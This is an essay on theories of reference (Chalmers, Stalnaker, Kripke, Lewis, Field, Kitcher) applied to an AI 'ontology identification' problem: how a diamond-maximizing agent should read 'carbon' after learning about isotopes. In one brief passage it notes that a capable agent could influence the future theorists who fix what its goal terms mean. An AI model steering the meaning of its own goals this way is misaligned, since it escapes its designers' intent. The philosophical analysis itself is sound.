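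Robert Stalnaker proposed that someone who is unsure what a speaker's words refer to should learn the diagonal proposition. A bystander who trusts the woman at the flea market should rule out the grandfather's world and keep the uncle's. Fusco uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to argue that demanding more would be unreasonable. An experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. He wakes her on Monday either way, and if the coin lands tails, he erases her memory of Monday and wakes her again on Tuesday. Suppose it is Tuesday, and Beauty thinks, "I am awake today." Her thought is about Tuesday, and she is awake on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. If she had to learn the proposition her words actually express, she would have to be certain of tails without knowing what day it is.

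### Chalmers's argument from learning

Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, reaches a similar view by asking what credences must attach to if people are to learn from evidence in the usual way. Utterson, a lawyer who knows both Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, knows that Jekyll has a property P. One in ten people with P has schizophrenia, but nine in ten people with both P and Q do. Utterson sees that Hyde has Q. Jekyll is Hyde, but Utterson has no reason to suspect it. If "Jekyll has Q" and "Hyde has Q" were the same object of credence, because they attribute the same property to the same man, Utterson would have to raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia from 0.1 to 0.9. Chalmers thinks this is clearly wrong, and concludes that credences attach to something else.

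Chalmers rejects the reply that Utterson believes a single proposition under two guises. He argues that standard probability theory has no place for guises, and that anyone who builds them into the objects of credence has accepted his conclusion. He doesn't think sentences can be the objects of credence either, because people have credences they never put into words. For example, someone in a hall of mirrors may know that there are only three red balls among hundreds of reflections. She looks at one ball on her left and one on her right, and thinks it about one-third likely that they are the same ball, though she has no name for either.

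Chalmers's own candidates are sets of *scenarios*. *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (Chalmers 2011) defines a scenario as a maximally specific way things might be, as opposed to a way they might have been. In the broadest sense, a scenario is *epistemically possible* if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything but H₂O. But nobody could have known that it is H₂O without doing experiments, so there are scenarios where it turns out to be something else.

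The *primary intension* of a term is the rule that gives what it picks out in each scenario, on the supposition that the scenario is how things really are. For a sentence *A*, Chalmers defines the value of the primary intension at a scenario *W* as

*P*(*A* | *D*),

where *D* is a complete description of *W*. This is the credence that an ideally rational version of the thinker would have in *A*, given *D*. For "plan B's stone is diamond", it would be 1 in the proton world and 0 in the mass world, the same pattern as the diagonal of the table.

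Stalnaker's diagonals and Chalmers's primary intensions can differ, and the difference matters for a diamond maker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Stalnaker wanted to describe what people communicate when they are partly ignorant or mistaken about what their words mean. His diagonal therefore uses whatever meaning the words have in each world. An agent that valued the diagonal could do well by using "diamond" to mean graphite, as could an agent that valued the sentence itself. On Chalmers's version, the thinker applies her present concept to a world where people talk that way, and finds only graphite that they call "diamond".

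### A rule without a definition

Nobody in the story could have defined carbon in a way that survived the discovery of nuclei. Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* that a thinker can have a rule for applying a concept without a definition of it. Their example, from the philosopher Edmund Gettier, is about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most readers judge that the belief Smith inferred is true and justified but isn't knowledge, even though philosophers have failed for decades to agree on a definition of knowledge.

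Chalmers and Jackson think most concepts work like this. Someone who has the concept of water and learns how H₂O is distributed, how it behaves and what it looks like can work out that water is H₂O. If she had learned instead that another substance, XYZ, played the same role, she would have concluded that water is XYZ. They use the term *application conditional* for a conditional whose "if" part describes the world and whose "then" part identifies what the concept refers to. They think such a conditional is *a priori*, meaning that a thinker can justify it without relying on experience, because the "if" part already includes all the relevant evidence.

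Their description contains the truths of a completed physics, the truths about what every conscious experience is like, a statement that there is nothing else, and a marker for who the thinker is and what time it is. They argue that this is enough to work out every ordinary truth about things like water, gold and life. In his later book, Chalmers defends a family of such *scrutability* claims. A review of that book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Constructing the World*, gives their general form, which is that every other truth follows a priori from some small set of truths.

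If Chalmers and Jackson are right, an agent that knew the full physical and mental history of the chemists' laboratory could work out whether plan B makes diamond. That history would include every sample the chemists kept or threw away and what they were thinking at the time.

### Fusco's rule for utilities

Chalmers's argument is about credences. Fusco extends the idea to preferences with a principle she calls *Sentential Utility*: for a rational agent, the value of a sentence is the value of its diagonal proposition. Writing †*A* for the diagonal of *A*, her version of expected utility is

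EU(*A*) = Σ *P*(†*E*) × *V*(†(*A* and *E*)), summed over the possible states *E*,

where *V* is the value of a proposition.

She tests the rule on a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one at random and may then switch. Call the amount in your envelope *M*. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain 2*M* or *M*/2, so switching seems to be worth

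0.5 × 2*M* + 0.5 × *M*/2 = 1.25*M*,

which is more than *M*. But the same argument, starting from the amount in the other envelope, favours keeping the one you have.

The mistake is to treat *M* as a single amount. The phrase "the amount in my envelope" picks out the smaller sum in some worlds and the larger sum in others. Let *x* be the smaller sum. Keeping your envelope gets you *x* if you hold the smaller sum and 2*x* if you hold the larger, and switching gets you 2*x* or *x*. When each world determines both what the phrase picks out and what you receive, both options are worth

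0.5 × *x* + 0.5 × 2*x* = 1.5*x*.

The rule ranks the two plans just as definitely, with the same threshold as for logical inductors. Plan B is better if the agent's probability for the proton world is above about 0.83, and plan A is better below that.

To use this threshold, the agent must assume that a carbon atom in the proton world is worth as much as a carbon atom in the mass world. The envelope case requires no such assumption, because a dollar is worth the same whichever envelope it comes from. But the chemists in the mass world, who were stricter about what they counted as carbon, may also have cared more about each atom. Fusco's rule takes these values as given.

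Even so, primary intensions are the strongest answer semantics offers to ontology identification. AIXI-atomic had trouble because its utility function could score only universes described in its own format. A primary intension covers every scenario, including those with physics that nobody has thought of. After a scientific revolution, the agent would have to find out which scenario it was in and apply a rule it already had, rather than invent a translation of its goal. The agent's own concept would contain the answer, though a sceptic could still call this a question about meaning.

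### The language of scenarios

The rule would be useless if the description of a scenario could include the sentence "carbon-13 is carbon". Chalmers therefore restricts descriptions to *neutral* terms, along with words like "I" and "now". Roughly, a term is neutral if a difference in surroundings could not make it mean different things for two people who are alike on the inside and both understand it fully. "Water" is not neutral. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where people use the word for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Chalmers thinks that words such as "and", "cause" and "consciousness" are neutral.

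The vocabulary of physics is harder to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objections to Generalized 2D Semantics*, Stalnaker and Laura Schroeter doubt that the terms used to describe scenarios have stable meanings. If "mass" works like "water", what it picks out depends on which scenario is actual, so we need a further rule to interpret the description of a scenario. Chalmers replies that we can replace such a theoretical term with a stipulated one whose meaning does not vary. For example, we could replace "mass" with "whatever property makes things resist a push". This would stop the regress if terms for causes and experiences are neutral, as he believes. The scenarios would then describe matter largely by what it does.

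He also doesn't need to suppose that the chemists knew the words, because he describes scenarios in an ideal language that has a synonym for every suitable term any possible speaker could use. When an agent learns the word "neutron", the ideal language already contains an equivalent, so the space of scenarios stays the same through every change of theory. But no real agent could write down a utility function in such a language.

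### Is this another state space?

In one of Chalmers's constructions, a scenario is a complete description in the ideal language, and descriptions that imply each other count as the same scenario. Stone constructs points from propositions, and List constructs worlds from sentences, in much the same way. An agent with credences and utilities over scenarios effectively has a state space whose states are the scenarios.

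Chalmers also argues that there are too many scenarios to form a set. For any number *n*, finite or infinite, it seems epistemically possible that there are at least *n* independent simple things, each of which may or may not have some property. That suggests about 2ⁿ scenarios, though he notes that symmetries may reduce the figure. Savage's theory and ordinary probability theory both start from a set of states, so neither applies directly to the whole space of scenarios.

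Chalmers suggests shrinking the collection of scenarios by counting two as the same if no finite sentence distinguishes them. The scenarios that remain do form a set, and he thinks they suffice for the meanings of sentences in human languages. They would presumably also suffice for an agent that wants more diamond, because its goal is a finite sentence. The state space that returns is therefore manageable in theory, and it has no bias towards any particular physics. It is still of little practical use as a list, since each scenario may take infinitely many sentences to describe. An agent would have to apply its concept only to the few scenarios it took seriously.

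Scenarios also idealize the thinker. In the standard version, every truth that anyone could in principle prove holds in every scenario, so scenarios can't represent doubt about a difficult theorem. Chalmers would like a version for ordinary reasoners, but this again requires deciding which impossible scenarios to admit. He calls the lack of a good construction perhaps the biggest open problem in that area.

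### How far do real dispositions reach?

On this theory, the rule for what a concept refers to in every scenario comes from how a thinker would judge cases on ideal reflection, so it can be only as complete as her dispositions to judge. Chalmers and Jackson concede in a note that she may be disposed to give definite answers only for possibilities that are "not too far from home". When a scenario differs greatly from what people take for granted, some of their concepts "lose determinate application".

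Isotopes are not a very exotic case, but carbon-13 fits only some of the chemists' beliefs about carbon. It reacts as they expected carbon to, but has a different weight. Chalmers and Jackson's main examples are easier, because H₂O has nearly all the properties people expected of water. To settle whether "carbon" applies to carbon-13, the chemists would need a disposition to treat reactions as more important than weight, or the reverse. They may have had one, but two-dimensional semantics doesn't guarantee that they did.

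Chalmers's definition leaves room for this, since *P*(*A* | *D*) can lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that even with a complete description of the actual scenario, an ideal chemist's credence that carbon-13 is carbon would be 0.6. If we put 0.6 into Fusco's formula as an ordinary probability, it falls short of 0.83, which favours plan A. But a probability usually measures ignorance, and here the chemist has nothing left to learn. If 0.6 reflects a gap in the concept, it isn't obvious that the agent should multiply by it.

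Different people may also have different rules. In another of Chalmers and Jackson's examples, the astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus, while his wife knows only that it is what her husband is looking for. If both were told everything about the solar system, Leverrier could identify Neptune from the orbits, but his wife would also need to know about his intentions. A diamond maker could use "carbon" as she uses "Neptune", for whatever its chemists mean by it. This would be a sensible design, because the agent would then consult the notebooks. But if one chemist sorts by reactions and another by weight, or if neither has a disposition that covers isotopes, deferring to them will not produce an answer.

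### The objections of Block, Stalnaker and Schroeter

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker published an influential attack on the whole approach in 1999, and Chalmers and Jackson wrote their paper partly in reply. In *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, Polger describes the dispute as being about whether microphysics can explain the facts about water a priori. Chalmers and Jackson think it can, and Block and Stalnaker disagree.

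One objection is that the conditional "if things are like *this*, then water is H₂O" is not a priori, because people judge that water is H₂O using beliefs about water that they learned from experience, and later experience could overturn those beliefs. Chalmers and Jackson reply that any relevant experience belongs in the "if" part. If an experiment might change a chemist's mind about carbon-13, they would add its result to the description and ask her again. On their view, once the description is complete, no evidence remains that could change her verdict.

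This reply works well against the worry that the chemist lacks some fact, but less well if experience also changes how she weighs facts she already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics think people learn to judge hypothetical cases through practice and feedback, and that others expect a thinker's verdict on an imagined scenario to differ from her verdict when she meets it. A chemist who only hears isotopes described might insist that all carbon atoms must weigh the same. After ten years of working with isotopes, she might find that requirement pointless. Chalmers treats such differences as failures of ideal rationality. That keeps the rule intact, but someone then has to decide which of the two verdicts is ideal, and it is hard to see how to do that without a view about what carbon is.

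Block, Stalnaker and Schroeter also object that primary intensions depend too much on what each person happens to believe. If reasonable changes of belief alter the primary intension of "carbon", the physicist and the chemist no longer share a concept of carbon. Mahtani draws out a consequence for the usual rule of learning, which requires a person's new credence in a hypothesis to equal her old credence in it given the evidence. If the primary intension of "this is carbon" has changed in the meantime, her two credences are in different things, and there is no reason they should be equal.

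Fusco is optimistic that two-dimensional semantics can answer this worry, because cases like Sleeping Beauty show that a proper rule for learning needs diagonals anyway. But Beauty's rule for "today" stays the same throughout the experiment while the day changes, so her case doesn't show how to learn when the rule itself changes, which is what the chemist would need. Two-dimensional theorists can accept that some changes of theory are changes of meaning, but then an agent with a goal may have an old desire attached to a concept it no longer uses.

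Schroeter's deeper objection is that there may be no stable rule. Chalmers and Jackson's picture suggests that competent speakers have something like an internal template that guides their use of a word in both everyday life and thought experiments. Schroeter thinks we can explain speakers' judgements better without one. Speakers may instead work out each new case from what they currently believe about the subject and what they want to use the word for.

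On this view, what a speaker's words refer to depends on how she *should* refine her criteria, given the facts about her surroundings and the theoretical and practical interests that the word serves. Her settled dispositions do not determine it. *Supplement to Two-Dimensional Semantics* (Schroeter 2021) attributes to Stalnaker the related view that the content of thought depends partly on external facts that nobody can know a priori, and varies with what we are trying to explain. Defenders of primary intensions can allow for refinement, but they count a refinement that departs from the speaker's original understanding as a change of meaning. Their critics think it may be a discovery about what the word referred to all along. If the critics are right, an agent that recorded the chemists' dispositions in 1850 and consulted that record about carbon-13 could follow it perfectly and still be wrong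 about carbon.

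## What does an old term refer to after its theory is replaced?

A speaker's surroundings may settle what her words refer to even if her dispositions do not. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this idea in the early 1970s. It suggests that an agent whose theory has changed should look at the things people were handling when they introduced the word and find out what those things were. Other theories of reference suggest other procedures, which don't all give the same answer for "carbon".

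### Following the samples

On the *causal theory* of reference, someone first applies a word for a substance to samples, and the word comes to refer to whatever kind of stuff the samples are. Other people then pick up the word from earlier speakers and intend to use it for the same thing. Putnam (1973) argued that people used "water" for H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry, because the liquid in their lakes and cups was H₂O. Kripke held a similar view of names. He took a proper name to be a *rigid designator*, which denotes the same thing in every possible world (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Frege's Problem*).

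Speakers can therefore be badly mistaken about the things they refer to. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, imagines someone who believes that tigers are spotted, plant-eating dogs. He can still use "tiger" to refer to tigers because his community includes people who can recognize them. Similarly, the chemists were wrong to believe that nothing could split a carbon atom, but "carbon" still referred to the stuff in their jars. This rules out reading the word as covering only indivisible atoms and so applying to nothing.

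The jars also seem to support plan B, the larger pile of carbon-13 diamond, but only if carbon-13 was not an impurity in the samples. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms, of which roughly 10²⁰ are carbon-13, so the chemists applied their word to carbon-13 whenever they applied it to a natural stone. But "gold" does not refer to silver, even if the first nuggets that people called "gold" were 1 per cent silver. To decide whether the carbon-13 was an impurity, we already have to know which kind the chemists were naming.

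Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". A sample belongs to many kinds at once, and the causal theory has to explain which of them the name refers to. When an explorer points at a tiger and names it, the animal is also a carnivore, a mammal and a vertebrate. Kitcher replies that the explorer would refuse to apply the name to many other mammals, and that the name refers to the kind that best fits how she applies and withholds it. Kitcher and Kyle Stanford later added *foils* to the theory, which are things the speakers would refuse to call by the name. Silicon is a good foil for carbon, because speakers' refusal to call it "carbon" shows that the word did not refer to chemical elements in general. But nobody in the story had ever held a stone of pure carbon-13, so such a stone was neither a sample nor a foil.

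People can also name things they cannot point at, such as the unseen cause of some effect. Nola (1980) argues that a definition of the form "whatever causes these effects" is ill-formed, and that it cannot explain how scientists introduce a term and later discover that it refers to nothing. Phlogiston was supposed to be a substance that burning things give off. If "phlogiston" had meant whatever causes burning, it would have referred to something, perhaps oxygen, and chemists would have been wrong to conclude that phlogiston does not exist.

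Nola concludes that speakers' theoretical beliefs must help fix a term's reference. Cummiskey, in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, similarly argues that only a theory combining causes with descriptions can account for terms that fail to refer. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, also defends a combined theory, arguing that purely causal theories make reference too easy and purely descriptive ones cannot explain how a term keeps its reference when the scientific theory changes.

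Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, also think that samples cannot select a single kind, and they let relevant future theorists help determine what a term refers to. For "carbon" this would presumably favour plan B, because later chemists classified elements by the number of protons. But the rule is a weak one for an agent to follow, because a capable agent could influence what future theorists say, and might count as one of them.

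### Carbon as whatever plays a certain role

If descriptions have to do some of the work, we need a method for getting a reference out of them. David Lewis supplied one in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He divides a theory's vocabulary into the new terms that it introduces and the old terms that people already understood. The old terms don't have to be about observation. The method then has four steps:

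1. Write the theory as one long sentence.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, which turns the sentence into a condition that things in the world may or may not satisfy.
3. Call any set of things that satisfies the condition a *realization* of the theory.
4. If there is exactly one realization, the new terms name the things in it. Otherwise they name nothing.

With "carbon" as the only new term and *T*[*x*] as the condition, the definition is

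carbon = the one and only *x* such that *T*[*x*].

This would help an agent in a crisis considerably. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, suggests that the easiest crises are those in which a *bridge law* connects a category in the old model to one in the new. Lewis points out that bridge laws, which most philosophers of science thought of as extra assumptions, can follow from the new theory and the definitions of the old terms. If carbon is by definition whatever plays a certain role, and physics implies that only atoms with six protons play it, then carbon atoms are atoms with six protons. A logical inductor with this definition among its axioms could prove that carbon-13 atoms are carbon atoms, and the probability it assigns to that sentence would approach 1. The agent would still face a question about meaning, as the sceptic says, but it could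 answer it by deduction.

The chemists' own theory is less helpful. We can add a fourth belief to their three about carbon atoms, that pure diamond consists only of carbon atoms. The two serious candidates fit these beliefs as follows.

| Belief about carbon atoms | Atoms with six protons | Atoms with six protons and six neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| They all react alike | Very nearly true | True |
| They all weigh the same | False | True |
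| Nothing can split them | False | False |
| Pure diamond consists of nothing else | True | 99 per cent true |

Neither candidate, nor anything else, satisfies all four beliefs, so "carbon" names nothing on a strict reading of Lewis's rule. Lewis thought this was the right result for "phlogiston" but too harsh for the terms of a theory that is almost correct. He suggested that such terms might name whatever comes *nearest* to realizing the theory, if it comes near enough. Equivalently, we could replace the theory with a slightly weaker one that the near-realizations satisfy exactly.

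Lewis does not say how to measure nearness. Counting the rows of the table favours carbon-12, but a chemist might reply that equal weight was a minor belief and that what matters is what diamonds consist of. If both candidates come near enough, the weaker theory has two realizations, and Lewis's rule again implies that "carbon" names nothing. The agent would then give both plans a score of zero. Lewis could reasonably hope that a good theory has only one realization, but an agent in a crisis has a theory that has just turned out to be false, and two corrections of it may be equally modest. He also assumes that the old terms keep their meanings, which a meaning holist would dispute.

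Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, grants that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong in a definition, so theoretical definitions are imprecise. But he argues that this imprecision is normally harmless because reference stays determinate. For instance, silicon isn't carbon, whichever of the chemists' beliefs we include in the definition of "carbon". This is a good reason to expect that an agent could keep most of its vocabulary through a change of theory without much trouble. Plan B is an exception because it consists entirely of atoms for which the choice of definition matters.

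### Newton's "mass"

The best-known case of two candidates that fit about equally well comes from Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*. Newton believed that a body's momentum equals its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. Einstein's theory of relativity has no quantity of which both are true. It has *rest mass*, which an observer moving along with the body would measure, and *relativistic mass*, which is

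rest mass / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light.

A ball with a rest mass of 2 kilograms, travelling at 0.6*c*, has a relativistic mass of 2/√(1 − 0.6²) = 2.5 kilograms. Newton's formula, mass times velocity, gives the ball's correct momentum of 1.5*c* if "mass" means relativistic mass, but only 1.2*c* if it means rest mass. However, an observer flying alongside the ball would find a relativistic mass of only 2 kilograms, while the rest mass is the same for every observer.

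Relativistic mass also does not preserve the rest of Newton's mechanics. Strassler, a physicist, notes that force does not always equal relativistic mass times acceleration. The ball responds to a sideways push as a 2.5-kilogram body would in Newton's mechanics, but to a push from behind as a 3.9-kilogram body would.

At 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by five parts in a thousand million million. Newton had no occasion to distinguish them, and his use of the word did not favour one over the other. Field therefore denies that there is any fact about which of them he meant. In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we should see "mass" as "partially referring" to both. Field calls this relation *partial denotation* and uses it to explain how Newton's sentences can be true or false:

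- A sentence is true if it is true on every candidate for what its terms refer to.
- It is false if it is false on every candidate.
- Otherwise it is neither.

"The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is therefore true. "The ball gained mass when it sped up" is neither true nor false in Newton's language.

Physicists' current use of "mass" is better evidence of what they now find convenient than of what Newton meant. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that the use of relativistic mass has declined, and that "mass" without qualification increasingly means rest mass. He attributes this to arguments in physics journals and to the habits of particle physicists. Suppose an agent wanted as much mass as possible and followed the textbooks. It would once have had a reason to speed up the ball, and without learning anything new about balls, it would later have lost that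 reason.

Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with an older example. Before Newton, people who called one thing "heavier than" another did not distinguish mass from weight. A 3-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a 1-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs half as much, so there is no fact about whether it is heavier in the old sense. A rock with both more mass and more weight would definitely be heavier.

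Field thinks our own words may be indeterminate in ways that only future physics will reveal. Insisting that "carbon" refers to carbon doesn't avoid this. The sentence is true, but on Field's account "refers" is indeterminate too. Every way of making "carbon" precise is paired with a way of making "refers" precise, and the sentence is true on every such pairing.

For the diamond maker, suppose that "carbon" partially denotes both atoms with six protons and carbon-12 atoms. Then "plan A makes diamond" is true, and "plan B makes diamond" is neither true nor false. But the agent wants as much diamond as possible, and "plan B makes more diamond than plan A" is also neither true nor false, so these truth values don't settle which plan it should choose. To decide, it needs a reason to prefer one of the two referents. For example, some philosophers think words tend to refer to the more natural kinds.

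### One word, several uses

Field assigns the same divided reference to "mass" wherever Newton used it, whereas Kitcher thinks different uses of one word can refer to different things. His example is the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston. Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas he called "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with the phlogiston removed. No gas fits that description, because phlogiston does not exist. But when Priestley reported how it felt to breathe the gas he had made, he was surely talking about oxygen. On Kitcher's view, some of Priestley's uses of the phrase referred to oxygen and others referred to nothing.

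*Genes* sets out the general theory. An *initiating event* connects a use of a word with the world. In such an event, someone is either in contact with a thing or decides to mean whatever fits a certain description. The *reference potential* of a word is the whole collection of initiating events that its speakers accept. To find out what someone referred to on a given occasion, we look for the best explanation of why she said what she did, assuming that her beliefs and desires are related to the world much as ours are. Kitcher thinks scientists try to obey three maxims, which can conflict:

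- *Conformity*: refer to what others refer to.
- *Naturalism*: refer to natural kinds.
- *Clarity*: refer to what you can specify.

If a chemist in the story followed conformity, she would have meant whatever her colleagues meant by "carbon". If she followed naturalism, she would have meant a natural kind, although elements and isotopes arguably both count as natural kinds. If she followed clarity and had just specified carbon as the element whose atoms weigh exactly twelve units, she might have meant carbon-12.

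Kitcher also distinguishes two intentions a scientist may have when using a term, a distinction that would be useful to anyone writing a goal for a machine. She may intend to refer to a natural kind, and be ready to abandon her description if it doesn't fit one, or she may intend to refer to whatever fits the description, even if that is not a natural kind. The chemists could have told the diamond maker which they intended. Telling it to keep the description would have protected them against an agent that reinterpreted too freely, but it would also have left the agent with nothing to make if the description required unsplittable atoms.

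Later interpreters can read too much into old remarks. *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential* (Thorsteinsson, 2017) describes a *retrospection problem* for Kitcher, in which later interpreters, rather than the historical speakers, select the beliefs that fix the reference. Once we know about oxygen, we can easily say that Priestley's successful remarks were about it. An agent would likewise use its own physics to sort the chemists' remarks about carbon, perhaps in a way that none of the chemists would have recognized.

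Hricko tries to avoid such anachronism by tying reference to the operations scientists performed. He argues that "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen, but that it would distort history to say it sometimes referred to free electrons. This approach seems to favour plan B, because the chemists in the story isolated carbon by chemical means, which keep the isotopes together. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, agrees that some central terms of phlogiston theory can be regarded as referring. But he doubts that the defence of scientific realism rests mainly on this, since the theory partly captured the causal structure of the world. An agent with a goal cannot set reference aside so easily, because if someone asked it to fill a room with dephlogisticated air, it would have to decide whether to supply oxygen.

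Kitcher's theory must also be extended to apply to goals. It assigns a reference to each individual use of a word, but a lasting desire for diamond needn't come from any one remark. If the chemists sometimes meant atoms with six protons and sometimes carbon-12, the agent must decide which of their remarks express the goal, or how to combine them.

### Adding up the candidates

The obvious way to combine several candidates is to give each a weight and take an average. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.6 to the six-proton reading of "carbon", 0.3 to the carbon-12 reading and 0.1 to the reading on which the word covers only indivisible atoms. To keep the numbers round, we can score the plans by carats of diamond. Plan A makes 100 carats on the six-proton and carbon-12 readings, while plan B makes 130 carats on the six-proton reading and none on the carbon-12 reading. Neither plan makes any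 diamond out of indivisible atoms. The scores are

Plan A: 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

Plan B: 0.6 × 130 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 78

The agent chooses plan A, even though the reading with the most weight favours plan B.

More generally, let *w*₁ be the weight of the six-proton reading and *w*₂ the weight of the carbon-12 reading. Plan B wins when

130*w*₁ > 100(*w*₁ + *w*₂),

which simplifies to

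*w*₂ < 0.3*w*₁.

If *w*₁ is 0.6, the agent chooses plan B only if *w*₂ is below 0.18. The weight of the indivisible-atom reading does not appear in this condition because both plans score zero on that reading. An agent almost certain that "carbon" refers to nothing would still choose between the plans by comparing the other two weights.

The chemists' actual goal counts atoms, and plan B makes only 20 per cent more atoms, so plan B's score falls to 72 and the condition becomes *w*₂ < 0.2*w*₁. If the indivisible-atom reading has no weight, *w*₁ must be above about 0.83, the same threshold as with logical inductors and Fusco's rule.

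As with Fusco's rule, the result depends on how much diamond is worth on each reading. If a carat on the carbon-12 reading is worth *k* times as much as a carat on the six-proton reading, plan B wins only when *kw*₂ < 0.3*w*₁. With *w*₁ = 0.6 and *w*₂ = 0.3, *k* must be below 0.6, but theories of reference give no value for *k*.

### Weights when there is no fact

If the chemists' notebooks would show which kind they had in mind, the weights are ordinary probabilities, and the agent should revise them when it reads the notebooks.

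If Field is right, though, the agent might read every notebook and find that there was no fact to discover. The 0.6 would then not measure its ignorance of anything. The philosopher Timothy Williamson would say that there is a fact even in such cases, but that we cannot know it. On his view the weights could remain ordinary probabilities, although no evidence would ever settle the question. Field finds this incredible. He accepts that some questions have answers we can never know, such as some about the inside of a black hole, but he doesn't believe that whether people before Newton meant mass or weight is one of them.

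Field proposes a different rule for belief. If *P* is an ordinary probability function, the agent's degree of belief in a sentence *A* is

*Q*(*A*) = *P*(it is determinate that *A*).

When the agent suspects there is no fact about *A*, its degrees of belief in *A* and in "not *A*" add up to less than 1. The difference is the probability that *A* is indeterminate. Field uses *P* only to construct *Q*, which represents the agent's actual degrees of belief.

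Suppose *P* gives 0.2 to "carbon" determinately covering all atoms with six protons, 0.1 to it determinately covering only carbon-12, 0.1 to it determinately covering nothing, and 0.6 to there being no fact about which of the first two it covers. The agent then believes to degree 0.2 that plan B's stones are diamond and to degree 0.2 that they are not. It believes to degree 0.9 that plan A's stones are diamond, because they are diamond whether "carbon" covers all atoms with six protons or only carbon-12, and so also if there is no fact about which.

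Plan A therefore scores 90, as before. Plan B scores 0.2 × 130 = 26 if the agent counts only what is determinately diamond, and 0.8 × 130 = 104 if it counts everything that is not determinately something else. A cautious agent would choose plan A, and a generous one would choose plan B. Field's theory is about belief and has no rule for choosing between these two ways of counting.

The agent could also keep the original weights and treat them as a compromise. Then 0.6 and 0.3 express how much each kind of diamond is to count from now on, and the weighted sum is a new utility function. The arithmetic stays the same, but someone has to choose the weights, and no discovery about the chemists could show that they were wrong. Equal weights for the six-proton and carbon-12 readings would favour plan A, as would any division that gave the carbon-12 reading more than about 23 per cent of their combined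 weight. This may be a fair way to settle a dispute between the readings, but it changes the goal rather than finding out what it was.

Before it amends anything, the agent should look for a plan that does well on every reading. If it could make 130 carats of ordinary carbon-12 diamond, it would do at least as well as with plan A or plan B whatever "carbon" referred to, and it wouldn't have to weight the readings. Natural diamond is nearly all carbon-12, so such plans may be common. When only plans A and B are available, the agent can't use this method to choose between them. Doing nothing doesn't solve the problem, because it scores zero on every reading and each plan scores more than zero on at least one.

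## If meaning depends on the whole theory, do values change whenever the theory does?

David Lewis's method for defining theoretical terms assumes that the words people already understood keep their meanings when a theory changes. Meaning holists doubt this. If what "carbon" means depends on everything chemists believed about carbon, the discovery of isotopes gave the word a new meaning. An agent that still wanted "more diamond" would then want something different than before. Premise 2 of the relocation claim, that an agent can keep valuing the same proposition after it replaces its theory, would be false.

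### Meaning as a role in thought

*Conceptual role semantics* is the view that a concept gets its meaning from how a thinker uses it. In a paper in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman counts uses in perception, in inference and in the practical reasoning that leads to action. The chemists used their concept of carbon in all three ways. When they saw a black residue in a crucible, they thought it was carbon, and they inferred that it would burn. If they wanted a fire, they put it in the stove.

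The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives several arguments for the view. Having a concept of something takes more than responding reliably to it, which even a thermostat can do. A person who has the concept of red also knows that red things are coloured and are not blue. The view also explains how someone can accept that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does. The two terms refer to the same stuff, but she uses them differently, as Tom does with "Orwell" and "Blair". Ned Block adds, in another of the Hong Kong excerpts, that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems with them, rather than from definitions in other terms.

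Supporters disagree about how far a role extends. Harman includes a thinker's interactions with things in the world, whereas Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, prefers roles that "stop at the skin" and treats reference separately. Hartry Field defined roles by conditional probability. Block reports that, on Field's definition, two sentences have the same role if they have the same probability given every other sentence.

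Suppose we use Field's measure to compare one chemist at two times. She gives a stone a 0.9 chance of being diamond if it scratches glass. She then hears that the jeweller who supplied it also sells hard imitations, and lowers the figure to 0.5. Her sentence "this stone is diamond" now has a different role, though she has only learned about the jeweller. We could avoid this by using the conditional probabilities she had before she had any evidence, which would bring the role close to one of Chalmers's primary intensions. But the chemists in 1850 had no probabilities for sentences about neutrons.

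### Quine's doubts

If a chemist found a sample that behaves like carbon but whose atoms weigh 13 units instead of 12, she could give up the belief that all carbon atoms weigh the same, deny that the sample is carbon, or blame her instruments. Giving up the belief would change the meaning of "carbon" if equal weight was part of the word's definition, but would only correct a mistake if it was an ordinary belief about carbon.

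Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argues that nobody has managed to draw a line between *analytic* statements, which are true because of their meaning alone, and other statements. The truth of "Brutus killed Caesar" depends both on history and on what "killed" means. Quine thinks we can separate a factual part from a linguistic part for science as a whole, but not for single statements, so he rejects the idea that an analytic statement is one whose factual part is empty. He writes that our beliefs are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", and when experience conflicts with them, we have a good deal of choice about which to revise.

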